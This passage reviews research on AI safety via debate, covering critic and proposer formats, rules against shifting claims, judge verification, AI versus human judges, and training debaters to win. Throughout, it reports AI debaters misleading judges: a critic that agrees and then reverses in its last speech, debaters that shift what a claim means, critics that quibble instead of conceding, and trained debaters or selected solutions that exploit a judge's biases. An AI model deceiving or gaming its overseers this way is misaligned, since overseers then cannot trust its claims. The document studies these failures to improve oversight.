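Neither experiment isolates the effect of speaking last, because adding a rebuttal also gives one side an extra speech. A cleaner comparison would give each side two speeches in both versions. The critic would speak last in one version, and in the other it would write both of its speeches before the proposer's rebuttal.

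The researchers who observed the back-stab propose simultaneous final statements but have not reported testing them. Simultaneous statements would make the game fairer, but each side could still save a false claim for the end, when the other could not reply.

Another option is to tell the judge to give less weight to late arguments. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) instructs its judge to discount final-speech replies to arguments made early on. This removes some of the incentive to wait, but the judge may also discount a real error that a critic was slow to find. Elasky and colleagues suggest a sequence of answer, critique and judgment, with no later rounds. This prevents back-stabs but gives the critic the last word.

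### Holding debaters to what they said

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes some of the most detailed rules against shifting claims, which come from OpenAI's 2019 debates about physics questions. One debater defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a worse answer by any means. In debates without a fixed structure, the dishonest debater could ignore questions or pretend not to understand them. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides often repeated their best argument in slightly different words.

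Stricter formats exposed another tactic, changing what a claim meant. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The debater used whichever meaning fitted the latest objection. Pointing this out took more space than the format allowed and did not reliably convince the judge.

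Barnes and colleagues responded with a set of rules. In each round, both sides simultaneously write two to four supporting claims, keeping the whole argument within 250 characters, and then write objections to each other's claims. They chose simultaneous moves partly because they worried that speaking first or last would give an advantage. Each debater must then concede or challenge every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the debater's own argument. If any objections are challenged, one becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge's verdict on the final round decides the whole debate.

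Under these rules, if a debater concedes that the gauge stood at full, that fact becomes part of its argument, next to the claim that the tanks had run dry. The rule adds no penalty for conceding, so a debater can still give up a minor point without hurting its case much. But the judge has to notice that the two statements conflict. In a later version, debaters could also argue about which answer the round's claims, taken together, supported. The team introduced this to deal with arguments that were misleading even though each claim was true, but it would also let an opponent explain why a concession defeats the conclusion.

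The team added cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what a claim meant. A debater can question a copy of its opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the claim, before the opponent knew which objection it would face. The debater can repeat the question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If the copy answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the debater can attack the step from greater displacement to an overflowing tub. If the copy's answers vary, the debater can show the judge the inconsistency.

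Because people can't be copied as easily as AI models, the team suggested that human debaters could return to the earlier round and replay the debate from there, or that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could answer the question. The team hadn't tested the version with teammates.

Barnes and colleagues developed these rules by playing debates among themselves and revising whatever failed. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. They found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but this is much weaker evidence than a comparison of judges' accuracy with and without it.

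A simpler approach is to instruct the judge without changing the debate. Under the instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, any argument that a debater doesn't answer counts as conceded, and shifting or contradicting one's own arguments damages credibility. If speeches have a word limit, a debater could exploit the first rule by raising more weak objections than the opponent has room to answer. The second rule could penalise an honest debater who narrows a claim after a good objection.

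### Changing the instructions or the reward

Experimenters can also tell debaters not to concede. Khan and colleagues found that debaters conceded more often when they revised their speeches in response to criticism, because the critic could ask a debater with the wrong answer for evidence that didn't exist. The researchers told debaters to ignore any criticism that would compromise their argument. They told the critic to help debaters keep defending their assigned side, and to suggest an argument that didn't need a quotation when none supported the answer.

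Telling debaters not to concede suits an experiment that assigns one side the wrong answer, because if that side gives up, researchers learn little about whether the judge can resist a persuasive falsehood. But the instruction doesn't train debaters to be honest, and it removes concessions, which would help a judge in real use.

In proposer-critic debates, the solution may well be correct, so forbidding the critic to agree could encourage false objections. Kenton and colleagues used two prompts for Bob, the critic. One told him to confirm correct solutions. The other, meant to avoid false objections, told him never to suggest that a solution was correct but, if he found no error, to point the judge to the part most worth checking. Training overrode both prompts, and by the end Bob often quibbled with the wording of problems and rarely conceded.

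If the effects of prompts don't last, the reward has to change. The researchers who observed the back-stab suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. They have not reported a test of this either. If the judge decides which critiques are spurious, a critic that can fool it about the solution may also fool it about the critique. The proposer would also have a reason to call every critique spurious.

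Even a penalty that fell only on spurious objections would discourage some useful ones. Suppose a critic gains 1 point for a valid objection, loses 4 for a spurious one, and gets nothing for staying silent. Objecting raises the critic's expected score only if it is more than 80% sure, because at 80% the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4). A critic that is 60% sure it has found a real error would keep quiet, although the judge would probably want to know about the possible error.

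In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that allowing draws did not make debate better than training without a critic. They also used the answer key to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, which meant supporting Alice when she was right. Bob improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was inconsistent or reluctant to change its mind.

### Finding the turn that changed the verdict

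Experimenters can trace the effect of a reversal by asking for a verdict after every turn. The human judges in Michael and colleagues' debates updated their probabilities each round. With an AI judge, the experimenter can run a separate copy for each turn and give it the transcript up to the end of that turn. In a back-stab, the judge's confidence in a proposal might go from 60% after the solution to 75% after the critic agrees, stay there through the rebuttal, and fall to 20% after the critic's final response.

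If the judge's confidence in a solution falls sharply after the critic's final response, the critic may have misled the judge or pointed out a real error. The experimenter therefore has to compare how far confidence falls for correct and wrong solutions. If it falls equally for both, the final response makes the judge more likely to reject solutions without helping it tell correct ones from wrong ones.

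This method requires an extra judgment for every turn, each from a fresh copy of the judge, because a judge that has already recorded an opinion may stick to it. It identifies the turn that mattered, but the experimenter still has to edit that turn to learn whether the judge responded to its argument or its tone. The back-stab was identified by reading transcripts, and nobody appears to have published a turn-by-turn analysis of such reversals.

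### Counting concede-then-reassert

There is less evidence about debaters conceding a point and then reasserting it than about length or invented quotations. No study of judged AI debates appears to have counted how often debaters do this, or measured whether it helps them win.

The nearest count of concessions comes from online arguments between people. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, studied a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and award a point to anyone who changes their mind. They compared comments that earned a point with comments on similar topics that didn't, counting a concession when a commenter acknowledged someone's point and then made a potentially contrasting one. Concessions were almost equally common in both groups.

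That result doesn't show that concede-then-reassert is harmless. The definition includes commenters who granted a point and then gave a good reason why it didn't settle the matter. If good replies persuade people and empty ones put them off, the two effects could cancel out in the total. The setting also differs from a debate, because the person who awards the point is the one whose opinion is being challenged. In a second collection of comments, where outside readers judged persuasiveness, Musi and colleagues found more concessions in the persuasive comments, though this analysis was preliminary.

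They also found concessions hard to count automatically. Words such as "but" and "while" often introduce a concession but have many other uses. On new examples, the program scored 46% on F1, a measure that reflects both missed concessions and false alarms and reaches 100% only when there are neither.

A more recent labelling scheme, from *Argument Collapse* (2026), comes closer to the distinction that debate researchers need. It labels essay paragraphs by function, and a paragraph can have more than one label. A paragraph that grants a point and then states the essay's main claim gets the labels "concession" and "thesis", while one that grants a point and then attacks the opposing view gets "concession" and "rebuttal". The first kind may be a case of concede-then-reassert, but the writer may answer the conceded point later in the essay. In the second kind, the rebuttal may attack something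 other than the conceded point.

For debates, a reader or a model would have to record what the debater admitted, whether the debater later returned to the original conclusion, and whether anything said in between answered the admitted point. Researchers could then compare win rates for the correct and wrong sides, and edit transcripts to test whether conceding a point and then ignoring it sways the judge. Deleting only "My opponent is right that the gauge stood at full" would show whether the admission made the debater more credible. Researchers could also add a sentence to the opponent's next speech pointing out the contradiction, to see whether the judge can recognise it with help.

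## Whether the judge checks the argument

Word limits, quotation checks and rules about concessions restrict debaters, but they don't make the judge test the arguments. In the invented debate about integers below 1,000, Bob objects that Alice's solution subtracts the multiples of 15 twice. One judge might write, "The critic has shown that the solution double-counts, so 467 is wrong." Another might try Alice's method on the integers from 1 to 15. These include five multiples of 3 and three multiples of 5, so her method gives 15 − 5 − 3 = 7, but eight of the integers are divisible by neither (1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 14). Both judges reach the right verdict, so an experimenter who only counts verdicts can't tell them apart, even though only the second would have noticed if Bob had made up the error.

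### Scoring a judge that likes to agree

Elasky and colleagues looked for signs of checking in debates where the judge could see the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems, with solutions graded right or wrong by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The proposer writes a solution. The critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. Both then write two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model from the same developer judges the solution. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy, using the proposer as the consultant.

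The proposers solved between 60% and 74% of the problems, so a judge that approved everything would look fairly accurate. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which, like MCC, penalises a judge for defaulting to one verdict. It relies on two quantities. For "correct" verdicts, precision is the share of accepted solutions that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. F1 combines them:

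F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation for "incorrect" verdicts gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

The researchers describe a judge that always agrees with the proposer, in a setting where 60.8% of the answers are correct. Its accuracy is therefore 60.8%. For "correct" verdicts, its precision is 0.608 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.608 / 1.608, or 0.756. Because it never rejects an answer, its F1 for "incorrect" verdicts is 0, and its macro-F1 is 0.378. The researchers say this describes their Claude Opus judge in consultancy, but the paper's error counts imply that this judge rejected about one solution in seven, so the example is better read as an extreme case.

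Macro-F1 also depends on how often a judge accepts solutions. Suppose half the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. The judge that accepts 50% of solutions has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and the one that accepts 90% has about 0.40. Judges accept more solutions in consultancy than in debate, so macro-F1 could be higher in debate even if the critic didn't help the judge tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

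The researchers replied by calculating what random guessers would score if they accepted solutions as often as the real judges did. For their larger pair of Qwen models on code, the guesser scored 0.498 at the debate judge's acceptance rate and 0.487 at the consultancy judge's. That difference of about 0.01 is much smaller than the real gap of 0.14. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which adds the share of correct solutions accepted to the share of wrong solutions rejected and subtracts 1. A random guesser averages 0 on this measure, however often it accepts. Debate still beat consultancy wherever it had done so on macro-F1. These checks answer the objection well, and ordinary accuracy had also risen by 8 to 11 points in the three original pairings where debate helped.

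### When a critic helped

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
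| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant and the two small differences are not. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen pair, for instance, wrongly accepted solutions fell from 16.0% of all verdicts in consultancy to 8.7% in debate.

A later version of the study also tested the three open-weight pairings on competition mathematics, and debate then beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. The gpt-oss pairing, which had gained nothing from debate on code, gained about 6 points on mathematics. But its judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate. The proposer's defence of its own work had misled the judge, and debate only brought the score back to about what it was with the solution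 alone.

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate needs both a critic that classifies solutions better than the unaided judge and a judge that treats the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the three pairings where debate helped in the original study, the critic was clearly better than the judge at classifying solutions. In the gpt-oss pairing on code it was slightly worse, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was better by only 0.7 points. A more obvious predictor, whether the debater model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, failed because this was true of every debater model, including those in the pairings where debate didn't help.

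The researchers tested how much the critic's advantage mattered by giving the larger Qwen pair's code transcripts to a judge as capable as the critic. They also tried both judges with simpler instructions.

| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
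| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Scores after debate hardly changed, but scores after consultancy rose with the stronger judge. This supports the idea that a critic helps mainly by knowing something the judge doesn't. It also shows that about half of the original 14-point gain depended on instructions that made the smaller judge worse in consultancy. The researchers treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing.

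A judge told to check an argument may still check it badly. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, work through an example and look for a concrete input on which the program fails. They seem to have encouraged the judge to invent errors. In one debate, both debaters correctly described a working program, but the judge claimed that it would overwrite the last item in a list. The line just above the one it quoted prevents this. With gpt-oss, however, the simpler instructions lowered the scores in every format, partly because the judge more often gave verdicts that couldn't be parsed.

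### Looking for verification in the transcripts

The researchers had Claude Opus read the judges' written reasoning and fill in a questionnaire about how they reached their verdicts. The questionnaire covered, for example, whether the judge had worked anything out itself or relied on the debaters' statements. Tracing a program on an input, rederiving a puzzle's rule or constructing a counterexample counted as verification. Restating a debater's claim as if it settled the matter counted as a shortcut.

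The verification rate is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that included work of its own:

| Pairing | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen pair, code | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini, logic | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus, logic | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss, code | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Smaller Qwen pair, code | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

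In the three pairings where debate helped, judges verified the argument at least 78% of the time in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct consultancy verdicts but only 31% of its correct debate verdicts. It was able to verify arguments, but did so less often when a critic appeared to have done it already.

Two code transcripts show the difference. In one, a program was supposed to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes, or report that no such tree exists. When the larger Qwen judge saw only the solution, it reran the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out that the program allowed totals that were too small. After reading this, the judge made up its own test, three nodes with a total of 3, found that the smallest possible total is 5, and rejected the program.

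In the other, the gpt-oss critic correctly reported that a program gave the wrong output for an input of 0, but misstated that output as 0. The program printed 4, and the right output was 1. The judge drew up a table of test results and wrote that the program would print 1 and had a special rule for this input, though the code contains no such rule. It accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The judge's table in that second case looks like verification, and Claude Opus, which read the text but didn't run the program, could easily have mistaken it for real work. The researchers haven't compared its labels with a person's. For code, they sampled about 20 transcripts for each combination of verdict and truth, so the rates have a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 points. That is small compared with the drop from 82% to 31%, and a reader with the same bias in every format would still have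 recorded a large drop. The absolute rates are less certain, particularly for the Claude Opus judge, because the reader and the judge came from the same family.

The verification rates also leave out mistaken verdicts, where a failure to check does harm. Judges can do a lot of checking while still relying on the debater's assumptions. In 89% to 100% of the cases where judges accepted a wrong solution to a logic puzzle, they had adopted the proposer's rule and checked the grid against it instead of the puzzle's own examples. The judges who questioned a fact-checking model made a similar mistake by giving too much weight to true but irrelevant answers.

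A later analysis casts more doubt on the claim that successful judges were independent. For the three open-weight pairings, the researchers compared the judge's recall when the critic was right and when it was wrong:

| Pairing | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen pair | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Smaller Qwen pair | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The larger Qwen judge had verified almost every correct verdict, but its recall fell the most when the critic was wrong. The researchers conclude that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic classifying better, with the judge mostly approving its answers. The critic probably makes more mistakes on harder problems, so some of each drop in recall would have occurred anyway. The judge and critic also come from the same model family and may share blind spots. Still, in the pairings where debate helped, the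 judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, as it would be if the judge simply copied the critic.

A low verification rate is therefore a good warning sign, but a high one isn't strong evidence that the judge would resist a false critique. An experimenter could test that resistance directly by replacing a sound critique with a false one of similar length and style and counting how often the judge changes its verdict. The test could also separate the two proposed conditions. The gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairings failed both conditions on code, so even a careful judge might have gained nothing from those critics.

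### What rebuttals added

Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response. In the three pairings where debate helped, this made no measurable difference to macro-F1, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems. With the smaller Qwen pair, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but the judge was no more accurate overall.

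One critique is enough for labelling solutions with these models. With Claude Opus, a single critique and verdict cost about $0.76 per problem, compared with $1.55 for a full debate. When two consultants each defended their own solution on the code problems, the larger Qwen judge did no better than with one consultant, and the smaller judge did worse. More text and computation therefore don't by themselves explain the critic's benefit.

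The result also means that these experiments provide little evidence about the long exchange of objections and replies in the original debate proposal, because the judges benefited from an independent second opinion before any exchange took place. The critic could also agree with the proposer, so it was more like an assistant examiner than an opponent rewarded for winning.

Rebuttals may matter more when critics often raise false objections. In these debates, critics objected to a correct solution in 0.8% to 1.7% of cases on logic and 3.0% to 10.7% on code. It is easier on code to write a plausible but wrong account of what a program does. One critic traced a correct program but left out a step that updated a counter. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace. With only one critique, the proposer could not have explained the error. The researchers say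 their results don't show what rebuttals would contribute during training.

### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

Most evidence on judges comes from AI models, because they are cheap and can read thousands of debates. People may respond to the same debates differently. Carro and colleagues compared AI and human judges on 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the government had funded exploratory research and then dropped it as unviable.

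The 16-point rise in human accuracy after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Of the 92 judges, 19 moved from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 moved the other way. In consultancy, 16 of 80 judges moved to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. Confidence rose less in debate, from 58% to 68%.

That rise probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, and with 92 people its final score isn't clearly above 50%. Two other groups also answered before and after reading a debate, both times before any group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, a smaller but still encouraging increase.

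The AI judges started from a very different position:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these AI judges, only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. All of them started with higher scores than people had after the debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. This left less room for a debate to raise their scores and more room for it to lower them. The study therefore doesn't show how they would judge questions as unfamiliar to them as these were to the human participants.

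The researchers instructed models to adopt a true or false general belief about each topic so that the judges would have something to learn. For example, a judge might have to assume that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. People who actually held the false belief improved from 20% to 44% after a debate, although this rise was not significant on its own. Among models instructed to hold it, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%. These instructions may not produce anything like a person's belief. The researchers told the model to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model could fail to change its answer because it was playing the assigned role.

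Adding more judges helped people more than models. Among human judges grouped in threes, the share of groups whose majority vote was right rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. AI panels showed no significant gain from voting. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate in groups of three, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Minority judges were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven. Those panels also used different demographic profiles, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

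### Judges who start with an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues) tested debate on Covid-19, a topic on which many people had firm views, whereas people in the Buenos Aires study knew little about their topics. The researchers recruited 34 people who held mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and 34 who were sceptical of them. GPT-4o argued for or against specific claims with access to reference sources, and the judges could ask questions during three rounds. Each person judged several claims, giving 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

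| Judges | Debate: before / after | Consultancy: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% / 71.1% | 63.4% / 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% / 69.0% | 59.3% / 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% / 70.1% | 61.4% / 60.0% |

The paper reports the largest benefit for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, but this is the gap between their final scores after debate and after consultancy. Both groups of judges gained about seven points from debate. They differed in how they responded to consultancy, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.13 for the interaction between belief and format). The study is better evidence that debate helps people with opposing views about equally than that it helps one group more.

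Judges often accepted a consultant's word. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge ended up wrong in about half of the 140 cases. Judges' confidence was also poorly calibrated after consultancy, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (lower is better). Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy.

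Liu and colleagues found that most human judges could not identify which side had used a rhetorical device, so debate didn't make them careful readers in every respect. But an opponent gives judges a competing account they don't have to think of themselves, and that may be enough to stop some people from following a mistaken adviser.

Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges on the same claims. After debate, GPT-4o with no special instructions was right 69.8% of the time, compared with 70.1% for humans. When its instructions included the human participants' demographic details and Covid-19 beliefs, it was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew these details and 77.3% if they didn't. The researchers think this suggests that such judges could be useful supervisors.

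Judges can be similarly accurate without making the same mistakes. GPT-4o without a profile gave the same verdict as the human judge in 67.9% of debates. That is only about ten points above the 58% expected from two judges who are each right about 70% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Adding the human profiles didn't increase agreement, which was 66.1%. An AI judge may therefore predict reasonably well how accurate people will be on a set of claims but predict poorly which arguments will mislead them. A control that removes an AI judge's errors could leave many human errors in place.

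Debaters' own opinions can affect what the judge sees. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* used moral dilemmas and contested questions with no answer key. The researchers asked four models for their views repeatedly and in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. Before some debates, they described a judge likely to disagree with the model and let the model choose a side. Models tended to choose the side the described judge would favour rather than the one they had endorsed earlier, so a debater that chooses its own position doesn't necessarily choose the one it believes.

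The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and no assigned personality. It favoured models defending what they believed, even though GPT-5 rated their arguments for the opposite view more highly. This may be because the judge shared many of the debaters' opinions and voted for conclusions it already accepted. The experiment can't rule this out, because it balanced the sides and the order of speeches but not the judge's own beliefs. Asking the judge for its view before each debate, as Carro and colleagues did in their later study, would show how often an argument changed its answer.

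## What happens to the controls when debaters are trained to win

The controls described so far come mostly from experiments with prompted debaters, whose habits stay the same from one debate to the next. During training, a model argues thousands of times and an algorithm makes the winning speeches more likely, so the model gradually shifts towards whatever persuades the judge. A word limit or quotation checker that worked on a prompted debater may fail on a trained one, because training produces speeches that nobody saw when testing the control.

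Suppose one speech in a thousand contains a trick that always wins. An experimenter who reads 200 speeches by a prompted debater has an 82% chance of never seeing it. A debater that picks the best of 16 drafts will have a draft containing the trick only 1.6% of the time. But if each round of training multiplies the odds of the trick by 1.5, the debater will use it in about 77% of its speeches after 20 rounds.

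Such tricks seem to carry over easily from one question to another. Kenton and colleagues repeated some of their mathematics training with a fifth of the problems. The model did much better on problems it had practised than on new ones when the reward came from the answer key, but this gap was much smaller when the reward came from an AI judge. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because the judge makes similar errors on every question while each problem needs its own solution.

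### Training debaters on hidden passages

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported the first clear case of debate training making a judge more accurate, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used hidden-passage questions and two rounds of simultaneous speeches. The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. Without this fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

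The debater wrote two alternative speeches on each turn. The program continued the debate from both, asked the judge for a verdict at the end of every branch, and scored each speech by the judge's average confidence in the debater's side. Training then made the model more likely to write the higher-scoring speech. This process did not use the answer key. The researchers trained a consultant in a similar way, with no opponent.

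| | Debater | Consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate before and after training | 31% / 67% | 36% / about 50% |
| Change in judge accuracy | +4 points | No clear change |
| Change in quoted words | +96% | −70% (barely significant) |
| Correlation of win rates between two judges | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The debater's win rate measures how often it beat other versions of itself from the same training run, while the consultant's measures how often the judge believed it, so the two rates aren't comparable.

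The debater nearly doubled the number of words it quoted from the story, whereas the amount of quoted text had stayed roughly constant in Radhakrishnan's earlier training runs. The judge can see the story only through quotations, so more quoted text should usually help it. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quoted text in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

A count of quoted words doesn't show whether the quotations were relevant. In one debate, copies of the fully trained model argued over why a family in a story was travelling together. The debater who argued that the family wanted to make money quoted the grandfather's complaint about their vehicle, "They never were any good," and presented it as disappointment with an investment. The line has almost no bearing on why they were travelling.

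Most of what the debater learned probably helped it argue either side of a question. Its win rate rose by 36 points but judge accuracy rose by only 4, as one would expect if the debater had improved almost as much at arguing for wrong answers as for right ones.

The researchers also found little evidence that the debaters' replies to each other mattered. Judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant and 72% when the researchers averaged separate verdicts on two consultants, one arguing for each answer. They were right 75% of the time when they read both consultants together and 77% in debate. One-round debates, in which neither side could reply, gave about the same accuracy as two-round debates. The opponent may therefore have helped mainly during training, when an unsupported claim had to compete with a better-supported speech for the other answer.

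### Testing the debater on a second judge

A trained debater may have learned a quirk of one judge. To check for this, the researchers showed the same speeches to GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge. They then compared the win rates the two judges gave to models from different stages of training. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.

So the changes that persuaded the training judge also persuaded GPT-4o, at least in debate. This is good evidence against a trick that works on only one model, such as a phrase that happens to confuse the trained version of GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers think the consultant's correlation was lower because it was learning such tricks. But GPT-4o may also have tended to agree with whichever consultant it heard, as GPT-4-Turbo did before its extra training. Its verdicts would then have varied little between early and late consultants,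 which tends to lower a correlation.

A high correlation can't rule out a bias that both judges share. If both favour whichever speech contains more quotations, whatever the quotations show, a debater that learns to quote more will win more often with both, and the correlation could be perfect. Both judges in this experiment are OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family and may well have similar biases. The researchers didn't test whether they do.

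Correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If a debater's win rate rose at a constant rate from 30% to 70% with one judge and from 48% to 52% with the other, the correlation would be 1, even though only a tenth of the gain had transferred. Experimenters should therefore also report the second judge's win rates and accuracy.

A judge from another developer would be a stronger test, and a human judge would be stronger still. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of judge matters, because two debaters that an AI judge rated very differently led people to almost the same accuracy.

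### Best-of-N as a rehearsal for training

Full training runs are expensive, and each one mixes the effects of the debate format with those of the training settings. Arcadia Alignment instead used best-of-N sampling to estimate where training would lead without a full run. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The resulting tree contained about 52,500 pieces of text and cost roughly $500 per question. At the end of every branch, a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" became the score.

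Once the tree exists, the group can calculate the effect of stronger or weaker selection without generating more text. Best-of-n means drawing n items at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the highest score. If an item has rank r, where N is the best and 1 the worst, the probability of choosing it is

P(rank r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r. The second removes the cases in which every draw ranks below r. The top solution in a pool of 50 has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. When n is 10, the bottom half of the pool has a combined chance of 0.1%.

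The critic uses the same formula with the ranking reversed, so critiques that lead the judge to give lower scores rank higher. The calculation starts at the ends of the branches and works back. It first averages each solution's scores against the selected critiques, then uses those averages to select among the solutions.

An invented example with three critiques per solution shows why selecting the critic might help:

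| | Judge's scores after each critique | Average, critic not selected | Average, best-of-3 critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Correct solution | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Only one critique exposes the error in the wrong solution. With an unselected critic, the wrong solution has the higher average and would win. A best-of-3 critic picks that critique about 70% of the time, and the correct solution wins.

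The real results were more mixed. When the group selected solutions on the judge's approval alone, accuracy on the programming problems fell as selection grew stronger, so even this mild pressure was enough to favor solutions that exploited the judge. On the visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic lowered win rates and raised accuracy on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. But selecting the critic's most damaging critiques instead of using its ordinary ones made almost no difference on average.

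Part of the critic's benefit may come from averaging. Even with no selection of critiques, each solution's score is an average over 50 of them, so one odd verdict has little effect. An analysis in a follow-up comment on the group's write-up separated this averaging from the selection of damaging critiques. Averaging had a large effect, while selection had very little except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

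### Checking whether the gains come from more text

Arcadia Alignment uses a token-matched baseline to control for the extra text in a debate. A proposer with no critic gets as many tokens (words and word fragments that models read and write) for thinking as the longest debates used.

The extra thinking raised accuracy in all three kinds of task. In two of them, accuracy still fell when the group selected for the judge's approval, so starting with better solutions didn't stop selection from exploiting the judge. Debate beat this baseline on the programming problems and the puzzles, so extra text alone can't explain those gains.

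The group suggests that extra thinking beat debate on the Lean proofs because these depend heavily on long, continuous reasoning. The models debated with their private reasoning switched off to save money, so only the baseline let the proposer use it. Rebuttals had also helped wrong proofs win, perhaps because the judge had to decide in one word whether a proof would pass a strict computer check and found a confident defence of a faulty step easy to believe.

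The baseline matches the number of tokens but uses them to give the proposer more time before it writes, whereas a debate gives the judge more to read. It also leaves out the averaging over many critiques. In a partial check on the judge's side, the group let the judge reason before answering the programming questions and sampled it eight times. This raised accuracy when there was no critic but changed little else, and the critiques and rebuttals still added more than the judge's own reasoning did.

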